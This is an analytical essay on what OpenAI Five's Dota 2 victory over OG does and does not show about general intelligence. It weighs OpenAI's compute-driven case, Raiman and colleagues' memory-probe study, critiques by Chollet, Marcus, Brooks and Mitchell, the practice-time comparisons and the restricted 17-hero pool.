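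The weak step in the argument is from getting better at beating the opponent to becoming more intelligent, because a program can also improve by learning more about Dota 2. Sutskever did not think existing methods were sufficient. In an email a month later, he listed key ideas that were still missing, including how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, and how it could adapt to situations it had not trained on.

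After the OG match, OpenAI acknowledged that its method might require too much experience to be practical outside a simulation. It suggested that this might matter less than it seemed, because it had trained a system to control a robotic hand entirely in simulation and then run that system on a physical hand.

### Subgoals in the program's memory

In a 2019 study, Raiman and colleagues investigated what OpenAI Five's network used in place of the hierarchy of goals that researchers had expected long games to require. They reasoned that the LSTM's memory was one of the few places where OpenAI Five could keep a plan for longer than a moment, so they trained small prediction networks, usually called probes, on it.

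The awkward part was labelling the training data. To learn that a tower will fall in a minute, a probe needs examples marked with what happened a minute later, but OpenAI's training data arrived in pieces only 34 seconds long. Raiman and colleagues used a label, y, that grows as an event approaches:

y(t) = max( γ × y(t + 1), x(t) ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

Here x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. An event 60 seconds (450 steps) away gets a label of about 0.61, and one 90 seconds away gets about 0.47. If a piece of data ended before the event, the probe's prediction at the end of the piece replaced the missing future steps. OpenAI Five's training used the value estimate in the same way.

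The researchers used 4,000 separate games to choose a threshold above which a prediction counted as a forecast that the event would happen. The 1,000 test games were all self-play. The abstract mentions planning "minutes before" the program acted, which somewhat overstates the 30 to 90 seconds they report in their conclusion.

Predictions of which buildings OpenAI Five's own team would attack peaked in accuracy at around version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. The program may have learned fairly early to organise an attack and then continued learning how opponents behave. But its opponents in self-play were also versions of the program, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it could anticipate people.

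Raiman and colleagues also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the network represented actions, items and heroes. Two embeddings are similar if their numbers follow the same pattern. The researchers drew up a list of pairs that do similar jobs in Dota 2. At the start of training, all pairs were about equally dissimilar. The listed pairs became more alike as training went on, levelling off at around 30,000 training steps, while the average pair hardly changed. Nobody had given the network information on which items or actions did similar things. The researchers call the result preliminary evidence of "a semantic understanding of game attributes".

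Even when a probe succeeds, the program may not be using the information to decide what to do. Researchers could test this by altering the memory and checking whether the heroes attack a different building. They could also compare the probe with one given only the current state of the game, since five heroes walking toward a tower already give a good indication of what will happen next. Raiman and colleagues report neither test.

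The study is still the best evidence that OpenAI Five had learned more than quick reactions. It also strengthens the argument from scale, because researchers had expected to have to design intermediate goals into such systems, and something resembling them appeared in a network trained only to increase its reward.

### Dota in OpenAI's case for compute and money

OpenAI also acted on these beliefs. The evidence comes from documents that the two sides in the Musk lawsuit released to support their own accounts, so the record is partial, but the emails were written at the time.

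In his June 2017 update, Sutskever reported that every experiment on the one-on-one version of Dota was using more than 1,000 processor cores. He wrote that the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger, and that OpenAI had to have ten times as many GPUs, the chips on which it trained its networks, within one or two months. Musk answered the next morning that they should find the least expensive way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint". That month he also asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 GPU servers to train programs for Dota 2, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed the court filings.

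In his email of 12 July, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000 and named Dota as one of the projects that would produce impressive results with the computation available. He also wrote that AGI could probably be built "with less than $10B in hardware". He had therefore made the case for scale and self-play a month before the public match with Dendi, and the win came as confirmation.

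On the night of that win, Musk wrote to his co-founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." By OpenAI's account, he and his co-founders spent the next six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company but failed to agree. Altman's testimony fits this account. In *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, O'Brien (2026) reports that Altman said Musk wanted "way more capital" immediately after the match. Altman also said that the win felt like proof within OpenAI that reinforcement learning could handle an enormously complex task. Sutskever testified that the lesson was "you need a big computer". The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits.

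Altman tried Microsoft again a few weeks after the win. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, he told Nadella that the five-player project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices and would lead to major breakthroughs. He thought it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". One Microsoft executive estimated that the deal would cost the company about $150 million, and Microsoft declined. Google supplied the computing instead. In early 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was still "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Nadella later testified that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 because he and Scott had come to think highly of OpenAI's work on language models.

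OpenAI's leaders were more easily convinced. In January 2018, when its bot had beaten professionals only at the one-on-one game, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had a credible path in competitive self-play, which had been "validated by Dota and AlphaGo". That April, Shivon Zilis, who worked for OpenAI and kept Musk informed, passed on news from Altman. She wrote that the bot's performance was rising so sharply that some people inside OpenAI worried AGI might come sooner than they had thought. Her email, quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, is second-hand but suggests that some staff were changing their forecasts because of Dota.

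In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI planned a final tournament "on an unrestricted game", after which "we'll call model-free RL complete". OpenAI Five used model-free reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns what to do without learning a model of the game that it could use to look ahead. The match four months later still had a restricted hero pool, but OpenAI retired the program from competition anyway.

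These emails are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the Dota results seriously, although several were also requests for money. They are weaker evidence that the leaders were right. Unlike the speeches, they constantly mention computation and rarely mention creativity or understanding.

The case for computation, Altman's claim about simulators, and the hypothesis about two-team games all concern the method. Brockman's claim about creativity and understanding concerns the trained program, as does the evidence from its tactics and its play with human teammates. Raiman and colleagues also probed the trained program, but their findings bear on the method too, because they suggest that ordinary training can produce something like subgoals without anyone designing them.

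## The case that the win says little about general intelligence

People often judge someone's general ability from a single performance, and they are usually about right, but the same inference can fail for a program. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, illustrated this in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), published two months after OpenAI's bot beat Dendi. A stranger who gives a tourist sensible directions can probably also explain how to pay for the bus. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can surely say whether a Frisbee is edible, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption and could not answer the question.

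Brooks calls this the difference between performance and competence. When people hear that a machine has performed a task, they credit it with the competence of a person who can do the same. In a later essay, Brooks wrote that such estimates are usually "wildly overinflated". Greg Brockman invited such an estimate before the OG match when he said that playing Dota takes creativity and understanding. It probably does in people. Brooks's observation means that the win alone could not show that OpenAI Five had these qualities, though it doesn't prove that the program lacked either.

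### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, explained why the estimate tends to be right for people and wrong for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through some general ability to learn, and can use that ability on other things. A chess program can get its skill through shortcuts that don't involve this ability, as Deep Blue showed.

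Chollet then argues that developers can "buy" skill. One way is to build prior knowledge into the program. If an engineer solves an IQ test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program gets the puzzle right, but only the engineer used any intelligence.

Developers can also raise a system's score by adding data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that action. With enough entries, it could play any video game well. But more entries would never make it better at handling unfamiliar situations, because its rule for what counts as similar stays the same. Chollet concludes that a high score on a task the developers knew in advance does not show intelligence, since they could have reached it without improving the system's ability to handle the unfamiliar.

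François Chollet wrote in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that OpenAI Five had trained on 45,000 years of play and could beat top players, but was "very brittle", because players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release. He added that it had not generalized even to the full game of Dota 2, since it could play only 16 of more than 100 heroes, though OpenAI gives the figure for the final version as 17. He also objected that matches against top players, in Dota 2 or any other game, don't measure generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones.

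Beating OG required some generalization, because OpenAI Five had trained only against versions of itself and OG's players were new to it. But the win is evidence only of what Chollet would call local generalization, which means coping with new examples of a familiar task. He contrasts this with broad generalization, such as a robot making coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and with extreme generalization, which extends to new kinds of task.

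The lookup table is also a poor description of what OpenAI Five learned. At 7.5 decisions a second, 45,000 years of play include about ten trillion decisions. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a match can combine in a hundred times as many ways, and the program's input had some 16,000 values. Only a small part of those combinations occurs in real matches, but the network still had to learn which differences between situations matter, without a hand-written rule for judging similarity.

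Chollet's weaker conclusion survives this. Suppose a system with broad abilities would have had a 90% chance of beating OG, and a narrow system with enormous practice an 80% chance. The win then multiplies the odds that the winning system is broad by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Someone who gave the narrow system a 5% chance would multiply the odds by 18. These figures are invented, but much of the disagreement is about the narrow system's chance of winning. Many researchers would have put that chance low before 2018. They had good reason to raise it after learning that a known algorithm had won with 45,000 years of practice.

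### Intelligence as efficiency

If skill is the wrong thing to measure, something else has to replace it. Chollet proposes skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains at new tasks for the knowledge and experience it is given. His formula is long, but in outline it reads:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

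| Term | Meaning | For OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tasks in the average, each weighted by how much people value it | One game, with 17 heroes |
| Generalization difficulty | How far a good solution differs from the simplest one that works in training, from 0 to 1 | The difference between self-play and matches against people |
| Priors | How much of the solution the system contains before training, from 0 to 1 | The reward weights, the item lists and other hand-written parts |
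| Experience | The relevant, new information the system receives in training | What it could have learned from 45,000 years of play |

Chollet measures the last three terms using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. For example, if a good solution takes 1,000 symbols to write from scratch but only 800 when it can borrow from the untrained system, the priors are 0.2.

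Experience can exceed 1 because the formula counts a lesson again each time a slow learner needs it repeated. Suppose two systems, both with priors of 0.2, reach equal skill on an equally difficult task. If one needs 0.3 of experience and the other needs 4.8, their denominators are 0.5 and 5, so the first scores ten times as high. The formula doesn't include clock time, and an hour of play adds no experience if there is nothing left to learn from it.

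Chollet also distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. The network that beat OG was a skill program, so on his account the candidate for intelligence is the training procedure, including whatever its designers built in. On that view, Brockman's remarks about creativity were about the network when they should have been about the training procedure.

The formula works better as a list of things to ask about than as a measurement, because no one can calculate OpenAI Five's score. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) notes that no computer can work out algorithmic complexity in general, or even approximate it. The ratios also depend on the choice of programming language. If the two lengths in the generalization-difficulty ratio are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. A language that adds a million symbols to both gives 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost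 1, so the same task goes from almost trivial to almost as hard as possible.

Gurevich, a computer scientist, also has a more basic doubt: he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but not that it is all there is to intelligence. Some critics ask where creativity fits in. Chollet himself says he is offering a useful definition, not the one true definition.

A definition of intelligence based on efficiency is also a poor guide to what a system can do. Skill is part of the formula, but a slow learner with formidable abilities can score below a quick learner with modest ones. For someone worried about jobs or weapons, the formidable system matters more, however inefficiently it learned. AGI is also partly a matter of what a system can do, but that has to include tasks nobody built it for. Those are hard to handle without the ability to learn, because even a thousand trained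 skills may not include the one that an unforeseen job requires.

### Forty-five thousand years of practice

Two days after the match, OpenAI said the program had practised for about 45,000 years through self-play, or 394 million hours. In an interview for The Verge's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches* (2018), Brockman assumed that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional. By those figures, OpenAI Five practised about 20,000 to 33,000 times as much as a person needs to turn professional.

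The true ratio may be higher. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that the system played 180 years of games a day, or 900 years counting each of the five heroes separately. The 45,000-year total therefore seems to include each game once, rather than once for each hero. A human player controls only one hero, so counting by hero would multiply the ratio by five. The professional's hours also cover the whole game, while the program learned only 17 heroes and never had to learn which items to buy.

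Rerun, the second network that OpenAI trained, did better than the first with about a fifth of the computation. If its hours of play fell in proportion, the ratio of its practice to a human player's was between about 4,000 and 8,000. For comparison, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, estimates that AlphaGo played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000.

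A common reply is that humans don't start from nothing. A teenager opening Dota 2 for the first time already has a great deal from evolution and childhood, including the idea that objects persist and that other creatures have goals. Childhood is easier to count than evolution. Fifteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 88,000 hours. Even if all of those hours are counted as practice and added to the professional's total, the program has still had nearly 4,000 times as much.

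There is no obvious way to convert evolution into hours of practice. Chollet argues that evolution encodes information in genes very slowly, and only about things that stay the same over long periods, so humans cannot have inherited much knowledge specific to a video game. He also treats inherited ways of learning as part of intelligence itself, rather than as a head start to correct for. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) more bluntly rejects the idea that evolution is just more learning, saying that such a loose definition would make rock formations a product of learning too.

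So the reply explains why people learn quickly, but it doesn't show that OpenAI Five does. It does weaken the suggestion that a good learning algorithm should learn as quickly as people even when it starts with no prior knowledge. If evolution took a very long time to produce brains that learn well, a teenager may not be a fair comparison for an untrained network.

In calendar time, however, the AI systems learned faster than people. Plaat notes that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, reached world-champion level in days, while people take years. OpenAI Five took ten months, while a player who practises eight hours every day needs four to seven years to reach Brockman's range. Chollet acknowledges that one could measure efficiency in time, computation, energy or risk instead, and says he chose information because he thought it most useful for guiding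 research. A laboratory may reasonably care more about the ten months when mistakes do little harm, as in a video game, but the 45,000 years matter more when mistakes break robots or harm patients.

A developer also has to train a network only once. OpenAI could then run as many copies as it had machines for, whereas a professional's skill can't be copied into another person. If the 394 million hours of training are divided among 33,000 copies, each accounts for about 12,000 hours, which is no more than a professional's practice. This is a good argument for the economic value of such systems, and Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. It gives less support to the claim about general intelligence, because every copy has the same gaps, and all of them needed more training when Valve changed the game.

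### Closed worlds

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, was making related criticisms before OpenAI Five existed. In a 2018 paper on DeepMind's board-game programs, he pointed out that DeepMind had given its Go program the rules, a search procedure and a network structure suited to patterns on a board, even though it described the program as starting from a blank slate. He argued that machinery that is enough for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi may well be enough for other two-player games in which nothing is hidden. But it gives less reason for confidence the more a problem differs from those games. One such problem is the game Diplomacy, where players have to form coalitions.

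Dota 2 is less like a board game, with hidden opponents and no turns, and OpenAI Five won it without any search during play. The win counts against a pessimistic reading of Marcus, that these methods would fail outside board games. It also partly supports him, because he expected each kind of problem to need its own built-in machinery, and OpenAI Five had a memory, a shaped reward and hand-written rules where DeepMind's Go program had search.

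In August 2019, four months after the OG match, Marcus described deep reinforcement learning as "a kind of turbocharged memorization" in *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In the Atari game Breakout, he wrote, moving the paddle up by a few pixels could ruin a trained program's play. AlphaStar had reached its best results on one map with one race, and switching races meant retraining from scratch. The revised AlphaStar later that year played all three races at Grandmaster level, which answered part of the complaint. But playing three races it had trained on didn't show that it could quickly learn a fourth. VentureBeat's *Why games may not be the best benchmark for AI* (2022) made the same objection more broadly, reporting that a model expert at StarCraft II could not play a similar game competently.

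"Memorization" is too strong a word for what OpenAI Five did, because few situations in Dota 2 ever repeat exactly. Marcus (2020) gives a more precise example in *The Next Decade in AI*, describing a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers, all of them even and so ending in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111, it typically answers 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. The network had done more than memorize its examples, but it had not learned to copy. A Dota 2 program could likewise handle millions of new situations and still go wrong when something changes that never varied in training.

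Marcus also disputes the argument from scale in the 2020 paper. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued that general methods with more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended problems such as games and speech recognition, where the task stays fixed. He argued that they did not show scale would work on open-ended problems such as understanding a news story.

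Marcus's expectations for those problems have not held up well. He used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of what he thought scale could not fix. Given a prompt in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. Its much larger successors handle such questions easily, and more data and computation contributed greatly to that improvement. But that evidence came from language models, and Marcus was still right that a win at Dota 2 could not have supplied it.

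### First steps

OpenAI had called its program "a step towards advanced AI systems" able to handle the real world. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collects similar statements about other systems and treats them as examples of the "first-step fallacy." She takes the name from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who got it from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that narrow programs and general intelligence lie on one continuous path, so that any improvement in the former is progress toward the latter. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

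The comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon works only if we already know that the method can't reach the goal. Mitchell's examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that one headline called a step toward general intelligence. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside board games, but GPT-3 was an early example of the general-purpose models that people now use for many kinds of work. The warning against assuming progress was fair for both in 2021, but it gave no way to tell which of them was a first step.

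Chollet writes that reaching superhuman skill through unlimited knowledge or data "does not bring us any closer to broad AI or general AI". He applies this to esports as much as to chess, and adds that researchers learn nothing about achieving generality from developing such systems.

Chollet's premises concern what a score can show. It does not follow from them that the work of getting a high score contributes nothing to generality. He describes skill and generalization as independent, in the sense that one can rise while the other stays still, but this also allows them to rise together. To rule that out, he would need to add that nothing developers learn or build on the way to a high score helps with generality.

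Chollet supports that extra premise with historical examples. Researchers learned from Deep Blue how to build a chess program but little about thinking, and by late 2019 he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. Those cases justify some suspicion, but they can't establish that the premise holds for every later system. Chollet allows that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize much better, and says only that a win at Dota 2 or StarCraft could not demonstrate such generalization. If he is right, work on those methods might be progress even though the win doesn't prove it.

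The word "unlimited" is also misleading, because OpenAI Five's practice was enormous but finite, and a laboratory could pay for it. Its developers were surprised that this was enough, so they learned something about the method, even if they learned nothing about how well the trained network would cope outside the game.

The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer took a position between the two camps in 2018. In New Equipment Digest's *Bot Conquers E-Gamer Teams in AI Breakthrough*, he called most AI systems "idiot savants" that can solve only one problem, but he thought reinforcement learning would probably help bring AGI closer. These views are compatible because the first is about trained programs and the second is about a method for training them.

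Chollet proposed testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers had seen. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of colored-grid puzzles, each with its own rule and about three worked examples. A much later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games. To make Dota 2 a better test, he suggested measuring how much experience a program trained on it needs to learn a related game, such as League of Legends. A simpler but weaker test would stay within Dota 2 and measure how quickly a program trained on 16 heroes masters ones it has never played. Chollet wrote that a strong human player can play a new hero at a high level on the first try.

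## Restricted rules and the small hero pool

Chollet and others complained that OpenAI Five played only part of Dota 2. OpenAI simplified the rules for every match. It lifted most of the restrictions within a few months, but the biggest one, the small hero pool, was still in force when the program beat OG.

The restricted features included wards, which players place on the map to see the surrounding area, and Scan, an ability that checks an area for hidden enemies. They also included killing Roshan, which yields an item that brings its carrier back to life, and summons and illusions, which are extra units that a player controls alongside the hero.

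| Stage | Heroes | Barred items and abilities | Couriers per team | Roshan | Wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, amateur and semi-professional teams | The same five on both sides | Six items, including Divine Rapier and Bottle; invisibility items; summons and illusions; Scan | Five, invulnerable | No | No |
| 5 August 2018, former professionals and commentators | Pool of 18 | Divine Rapier and Bottle; summons and illusions; Scan | Five, invulnerable | Yes | Yes |
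| 22–23 August 2018, The International | Line-ups set by a third party | Divine Rapier and Bottle; summons and illusions | One, mortal | Yes | Yes |
| 13 April 2019, OG | Pool of 17 | Items that let a player control several units | One, mortal | Yes | Yes |

Accounts of the rules differ. Berner and colleagues list only two limitations for the final version, the hero pool and the items for controlling several units. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reported that the OG match also barred Divine Rapier, Bottle and Scan. The program had been training with Bottle since October 2018 and with Divine Rapier since November, so Upcomer may have been repeating the previous summer's list. But OpenAI had announced rules similar to those at The International, and it may have kept some bans for the match. Dot Esports wrote that the human team on 5 August could choose any hero.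 That is probably a mistake, because OpenAI counted 11 million possible match-ups for that event, which is correct only if both teams chose from the same 18 heroes.

Most of the early restrictions covered parts of the game that OpenAI had not yet built into its system. In June 2018, OpenAI acknowledged that wards and Roshan were central to professional play, and that the hero limit made the game "very different from how Dota is played at world-elite level", though it thought the difference from ordinary public games was smaller. The ban on items such as Manta Style and Necronomicon was never lifted. According to Berner and colleagues, the team left these items out to avoid the technical complexity of making the program control several units at once.

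In *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually*, the journalist Paez compared the June version to tee-ball, the children's form of baseball. Both teams had to play the same five heroes, so the human players could not choose heroes that complemented one another. Paez also predicted that the program would not beat cunning human opponents until it learned to use the missing elements. By July, OpenAI had added wards, Roshan and 13 more heroes, and the program had learned to play with them. OpenAI noted that many commentators had expected this to take another year.

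A small change to the courier rule had a large effect on play. With five invulnerable couriers, healing items arrived constantly, so the program's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to go home and recover. OpenAI credited the extra couriers for the program's high-pressure style, and many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. The program had only six days to train with a single courier before The International, but OpenAI did not think the change caused its two losses there. By the time it played OG, it had trained with a single courier for almost eight months, so the objection about couriers does not apply to that win.

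OpenAI called the couriers its last major restriction, but its program still played only 18 heroes. That limit makes the claim hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had written about heroes in June.

### How much of the game was missing

With a pool of 17, the first team has 6,188 possible line-ups of five, and the second can choose from the remaining 12 heroes in 792 ways:

6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

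The same calculation for the full game's 117 heroes gives:

167,549,733 × 134,153,712 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶

The match against OG therefore allowed about one in 4.6 billion of the full game's match-ups.

That fraction greatly overstates the loss. When OpenAI dropped a single hero, Lich, from its pool of 18, the number of match-ups fell from 11 million to 4.9 million, even though removing one hero leaves most of the game intact. Many match-ups play almost alike, because swapping one hero for a similar one barely changes a team's plan. Many others would never occur in serious play, such as those in which all five heroes on a team need the same role.

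Counting single heroes or pairs gives a more sensible range. The pool contained 17 of 117 heroes, or about one in seven, and 136 of the 6,786 possible pairs, or one in 50. If most of what matters in a line-up is how two heroes combine or counter each other, the OG match covered about 2% of those interactions.

These counts don't show which kinds of play were missing. OpenAI did not choose the heroes and items at random, and it excluded summons and illusions entirely. Controlling several units at once is a distinct skill in Dota 2. AlphaStar controlled whole armies in StarCraft II, so a program can learn a similar skill, but the win over OG is not evidence that OpenAI Five could.

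The small pool also let the program practise a much larger share of the possible match-ups. At 45 minutes a match, 45,000 years of play come to about 525 million matches, enough to play each of the 4.9 million match-ups about a hundred times. In the full game, the same amount of practice would cover at most one match-up in 43 million, so almost every match-up would be new to the program. A professional who has played for 20,000 hours has completed perhaps 27,000 matches, so almost all of the match-ups even in the small pool would be new to them.

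The small hero pool also made drafting easier. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out on his blog that OpenAI could evaluate every combination of heroes only because there were so few. At a million match-ups a second, evaluating all 4.9 million would take five seconds, while evaluating those in the full game would take about 700 years. Irpan thought a program could learn to draft from the full pool without evaluating every combination, but OpenAI Five did not demonstrate this because it drafted using look-ahead search.

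### What the rules did to the human players

The restrictions also made much of the human players' knowledge useless. Professionals spend years learning what more than a hundred heroes can do, which ones counter which, and when an unexpected pick will ruin an opponent's plan, but these games used only 17 heroes. OG's players had built their careers on the full game, while OpenAI Five had practised little except the reduced one. Similarly, a chess champion who agreed to play without bishops might lose to someone who had only ever played that way, and still be the better player at ordinary chess.

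WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* made a milder version of this complaint, saying the win came with "a bit of an asterisk" because the rules took many options away from the professionals.

The drafts give some support to the critics. On 5 August 2018, human observers thought the line-ups for the first game were about even, but the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%, according to OpenAI. After the second draft, its estimate was 76%. It won both games. In the first game against OG, OG's first pick raised the program's estimate of its chances from 52.8% to 65.1%, and OG's next two picks raised it further. OG's last two picks were the best available by the program's estimate.

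Those estimates come from games in which the program played both sides, so they show how good a line-up is when the program plays it and may be wrong for people. The program undervalued the hero Earthshaker, for instance, because it had trouble with the geometry of his Fissure ability, which creates a barrier. One of OG's picks was Riki, whom Berner and colleagues say people and the program play very differently. According to WIN.gg, OG had also built an unorthodox line-up to exploit weaknesses it thought the program had, and lost partly because its tactics were untested. A team that knew the 17-hero game well might have had better tactics ready, but OG might also have lost faster with a conventional line-up. It played more conventionally in the second game and lost in 21 minutes.

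OpenAI's private matches give a better idea of how much depended on the draft. In January 2019, the program played two mirror matches against the professional team SG Esports, in which both sides had the same heroes, so neither could gain an advantage from the draft. It won both in under 28 minutes. It also won two games against Team Lithium and one against SG Esports with pre-set line-ups from The International, where it had lost the previous August. Against Alliance, it won a game that Berner and colleagues list as "reverse drafted", which presumably means the teams exchanged line-ups.

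So the draft is unlikely to explain the program's record. The mirror matches are weaker evidence against the broader complaint about preparation, because SG Esports was also playing a form of Dota 2 that it had no professional reason to practise. Much of what professionals know still applied, since the map was the usual one, most of the items were available, and they already knew how to play as and against the 17 heroes. OpenAI could have tested how much the unfamiliar rules mattered by giving a professional team a few weeks to practise the reduced game before the match.

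### Adding more heroes

Berner and colleagues call the small hero pool one of their program's primary limitations, and they ran an experiment to estimate the effect of a larger one. They trained small-scale versions of the program from scratch with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes. In each training game, each team received five random heroes from the pool. The researchers then tested every version on the smallest pool, which had five heroes, to compare them on the same task.

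The version with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of the version with 17. Berner and colleagues conjectured that a full run on the scale of Rerun could reach a similarly high level with the larger pool in about 20% more training time. (A speed of 0.8 strictly implies 25% more.)

The program learned to play the five test heroes almost as quickly with a pool of 80 heroes as with a pool of 17, even though the larger pool gave it only about a fifth as much practice with each. Any one hero is on a given team in 29% of games with 17 heroes in the pool, but in only 6% with 80. Much of what the program learned from one hero apparently helped with others.

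But the test included none of the other 75 heroes, so it could not show how well the program played them. It also covered only the early part of training, and Berner and colleagues warn that the slowdown could get worse later. There is good reason to expect this, because a beginner mostly needs skills that apply to every hero, such as collecting gold and staying alive, while beating professionals depends more on the details of particular heroes and match-ups.

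OpenAI saw very little slowdown in training when it went from five heroes to 18. After The International it worked hard to add more, training for several weeks with pools of up to 25. The new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but OpenAI judged that they would not reach professional level before the match with OG. It went back to a smaller pool, and it removed Lich because a game update had changed his abilities.

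OpenAI did not have time to find out what had gone wrong. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need a better way of matching opponents, or that new heroes might need longer to catch up. The last explanation would reconcile the failure with the 80-hero experiment, in which the program learned every hero from the beginning. In the 25-hero attempt, it had to learn new heroes in games full of heroes it had already mastered.

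The obvious way to check would have been a full-scale training run from scratch with 80 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. If the conjecture was right, that run would have needed about 190 petaflop/s-days of compute, a quarter of what OpenAI had used to train the program that beat OG. Berner and colleagues report no such run, so the claim that their method extends to most of the game's heroes remains a conjecture.

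The closest test of a larger hero pool came from Tencent's Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type as Dota 2, known as a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye and colleagues at Tencent (2020) trained a program with a pool of 40 heroes, and it beat professional players. Forty heroes allow about 214 billion match-ups, some 44,000 times as many as in the OG match.

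Ye and colleagues enlarged the hero pool using a curriculum, which trains the program on easier versions of the problem first. They trained separate networks on small, fixed groups of heroes, then trained a single network to imitate them all, and finally had that network train by playing random line-ups from the whole pool. This avoids the difficulty OpenAI suspected, that a beginner has to learn among experts.

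Tencent's result makes it much more plausible that reinforcement learning could handle a large hero pool in Dota 2. It doesn't confirm OpenAI's conjecture, because the game was different, the training method had extra stages, and the 40 heroes were only part of the Honor of Kings roster.

After the OG match, WIN.gg thought the program would soon beat professionals without restrictions. Irpan was more doubtful, because OpenAI had planned no more public events and a larger hero pool would add to the cost of an already expensive project. OpenAI did stop there, as he expected. Since then, no program appears to have beaten a professional team at Dota 2 with its full set of heroes, or at League of Legends, its main rival.

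In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best human League of Legends team to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, in 2026, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*. The 2025 world champions, T1, accepted, according to Sheep Esports, although nobody had settled a date or the players. The challenge shows that people still thought there was something left to prove in these games seven years after OpenAI Five, but it has not yet produced a result. The lack of an AI win at the full game is also weak evidence that such a win is out of reach, since few laboratories have had much reason to spend money on it after 2019.

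### The claims that survive the restrictions

Cutting the pool to 17 heroes leaves in place most of the difficulties that OpenAI listed in 2018. Matches are just as long, opponents are just as hard to see, and a player still has thousands of actions to choose from. The restrictions therefore only slightly weaken the win as evidence that a program can cope with delay and hidden information.

The restrictions seriously weaken any claim that the program understood Dota 2 broadly. The small hero pool removed variety, and coping with variety is the part of the game that most resembles general intelligence. Professionals facing an unusual combination of heroes have to work out how it is likely to play from what they know about each hero. OpenAI Five may have been able to do this with its 17 heroes, but it had practiced with them so much that its win is poor evidence that it could. OpenAI Five beat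 the world champions at a smaller version of the game, which the champions had not trained for.

The method looks stronger, because people can judge it by how it handled each change to the rules. Between June 2018 and April 2019, OpenAI added wards, Roshan, invisibility, and a mortal courier, and more than tripled the number of heroes, without replacing the learning algorithm. Critics who saw the early restrictions as signs of a basic weakness were mostly wrong. But each addition took engineering work, and the program was not ready for a new part of the game until people had built that part into the system and trained the program on it.

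This run of successes ended when OpenAI tried to expand the hero pool. Its conclusion that scale was the fundamental improvement it needed was therefore about Dota 2 with 17 heroes. Several more weeks of training were not enough for 25 heroes, and OpenAI retired the program before finding out whether a few more months would have been enough or whether it needed a different training method.

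## Unequal interfaces, speed and the question of fairness

OG's players watched a screen and used a mouse and keyboard, while OpenAI Five received numbers from the game software and sent commands directly to it. If that difference decided the match, the win is poor evidence of planning or teamwork, regardless of how many heroes were allowed. DeepMind faced the same complaint about AlphaStar and did more than OpenAI to test it.

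### Information and commands

A Dota 2 player's screen shows one part of the map in detail. To follow a fight elsewhere or check an enemy's items, the player has to move the view or click, and may miss something in the meantime. OpenAI Five received the details of every visible unit at every step. The Register (2018) pointed out that both sides could get the same information, but not at the same time. Greg Brockman told its reporters that the program's situation was "like playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames".

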